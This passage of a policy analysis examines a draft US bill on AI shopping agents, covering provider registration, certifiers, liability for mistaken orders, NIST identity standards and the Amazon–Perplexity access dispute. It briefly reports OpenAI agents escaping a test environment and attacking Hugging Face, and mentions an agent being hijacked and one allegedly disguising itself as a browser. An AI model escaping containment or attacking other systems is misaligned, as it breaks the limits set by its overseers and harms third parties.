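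The certification bodies would be private organisations that publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with the duties unless someone showed otherwise. To keep the certifiers independent, the draft excludes any body that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier with five clients that each supplied 20% of its income would pass this test, even though all its income came from the industry. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest but, unlike these certifiers, they have professional regulators.

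The definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. A homeowner running an open-source agent on their own computer would therefore have to register with a federal agency before the agent could order a bracket through Walmart's interface. As both provider and user, the homeowner would also owe themselves a duty of loyalty that they could not waive.

Requiring people who run their own agents to register is hard to justify by the Cambridge Analytica example, in which one app reached the data of millions of people, because someone who runs their own agent has no customers to betray. The better reason is security, since a platform can't easily distinguish a hobbyist's agent from a criminal's agent that claims to be one. A short automatic registration, combined with a low limit on requests and spending, would deal with most of that concern. Open access with no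 register would be simplest for hobbyists and small developers, but platforms would then decide alone whom to trust, as they do now.

### What the bill leaves to other law

Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two large omissions in the bill. The bill does not specify when an agent's order binds the user, or how to divide the losses when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Existing rules on contracts and card payments, with their uncertainties, would still govern such cases.

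The draft has one clause about mistakes. It would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The clause doesn't mention harm to users, although agents spend their money. The group would have to be set up within 180 days of enactment, but the draft sets no deadline for its proposals.

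The Federal Reserve is neither a member of the group nor one of the bank regulators the FTC must coordinate its rules with. This is an odd omission for a bill about software that makes payments, since the Fed supervises many banks and operates payment systems.

| Mistaken order | What the draft might add | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| A part for the wrong refrigerator | The agent acted against the owner's directions, and the owner could complain to the FTC | Who pays the $11 to return it |
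| The right bracket, after the owner had fixed the shelf | A prudent person might have taken a new photograph first | Whether one old photograph is enough for a breach |
| A $190 relay ordered by a hijacked agent | The provider should perhaps have foreseen the attack | Whether the owner, bank, seller or provider loses the $190 |

The bill could make the most difference in the second row, because the owner there has almost no claim against the seller. A duty of care would focus on how the agent reached its decision, and relying on a week-old photograph looks careless when the shelf has a camera in front of it.

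Enforcement would be weak for small losses. The draft treats each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that reached 100,000 households could become very expensive for the provider, but a single wrong bracket probably would not. A provider has to take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents within the duties, and the draft attributes violations to it when they form a pattern. Another clause seems to let the FTC deregister a provider after one violation by its agent. Warner's office refers to "repeat violations" in its explanation, which suggests that the stricter reading is unintended.

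The draft also gives users no right to sue, although another bill in the same package would let survivors of child sexual abuse material sue when somebody misuses their likeness, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Claims under state law would survive unless they conflicted with the Act. A right to sue would be of little use for an $11 loss anyway, unless many owners could bring their claims together.

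The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and academics, addresses the contract question in its 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumers. The rules start from the principle that an assistant's actions count as those of the consumer who uses it, and that consumer law continues to protect that person. The owner would therefore be bound by the order for the bracket but would keep the right to withdraw from it. The model rules are a proposal for legislators and are not binding. However, they show that a rule on attribution can be short, and Congress could add one to the AI AGENT Act without deciding every question of fault.

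### Standards for identifying an agent

Much of the bill depends on technical standards that nobody has yet settled. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, 180 days to identify open protocols or write model standards where none exist. These would cover credentials that limit what an agent may do, proof of the agent's identity and registration, real-time revocation, and auditable records.

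In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they may access. NIST also announced a wider initiative on agent standards that month. The concept paper's questions include how far existing standards such as OAuth can do the job, and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The paper is mainly about agents inside organisations, where one employer controls the staff, the software and most of the systems. A household's agent has a harder task because it has to prove its identity and authority to shops and payment companies that have no prior relationship with it.

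In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman suggested that Warner had probably released the June draft only for discussion because the technical prerequisites were missing. The bill's timetable supports her view. Platforms would have to give agent providers full documentation of their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, 60 days before NIST's standards were due, so a platform that built its interface on time might have to rebuild it. The Act itself might not take effect for a year.

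### May a shop refuse the owner's agent?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading US test of a seller's right to refuse shopping agents. Perplexity is an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It alleged that the agent entered accounts without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should be able to do what the customer can.

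In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of its site. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Later that month the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the injunction. Both orders were interim, so neither settled whether a user's permission is enough.

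Under the judge's reasoning, an agent also needs the shop's permission. Even if a homeowner consents to buying the bracket and has a valid account, the agent's visit may break the law if the shop has objected. In an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the anti-hacking law when it kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

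Sellers have some good reasons to refuse agents access. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour, which costs the shop money even though the agent buys nothing. Agents also pose security risks. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the incident as a reason to let platforms impose security conditions and expel dangerous agents. It also asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways in.

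Shops also have less admirable reasons to keep out other agents. A shop earns money from advertisements and impulse purchases, but an agent that searches only for part number DB-2047 will ignore the advertisements and buy nothing else. The shop may also have its own agent to promote. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, no agent could compare the bracket's price across all of them, and the owner would have to do it by hand again.

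The bill would allow refusals for the first kind of reason and forbid them for the second. A large platform would have to admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If its own agent could reorder a part from a customer's purchase history, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. Walmart, which sometimes asks for further approval below the customer's spending limit, could probably continue to do so if it treated all agents alike and could give a security reason.

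A platform that refused an agent access on security or privacy grounds would have to tell the provider why and send the FTC a report, which would become public in edited form. The provider would get 14 days to fix the problem, though the June draft put that figure in brackets as provisional. The platform could keep the agent out until the provider had shown that it met the standard. The provider could appeal to the FTC, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision, and the FTC could restore access only if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. Waiting two weeks to replace a sagging refrigerator shelf would do little harm, but a small agent company might not survive losing access to Amazon for six months while the FTC considered its appeal.

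The bill would not automatically give Comet's agent a right of access, because the agent works through the customer's browser, an arrangement the bill leaves out. To gain that right, Perplexity would have to register with the FTC, identify its agent openly and use the interface Amazon provided. Amazon could no longer refuse access simply because it had not given permission. If Amazon's account is correct, Perplexity would also have to stop passing its agent off as a person.
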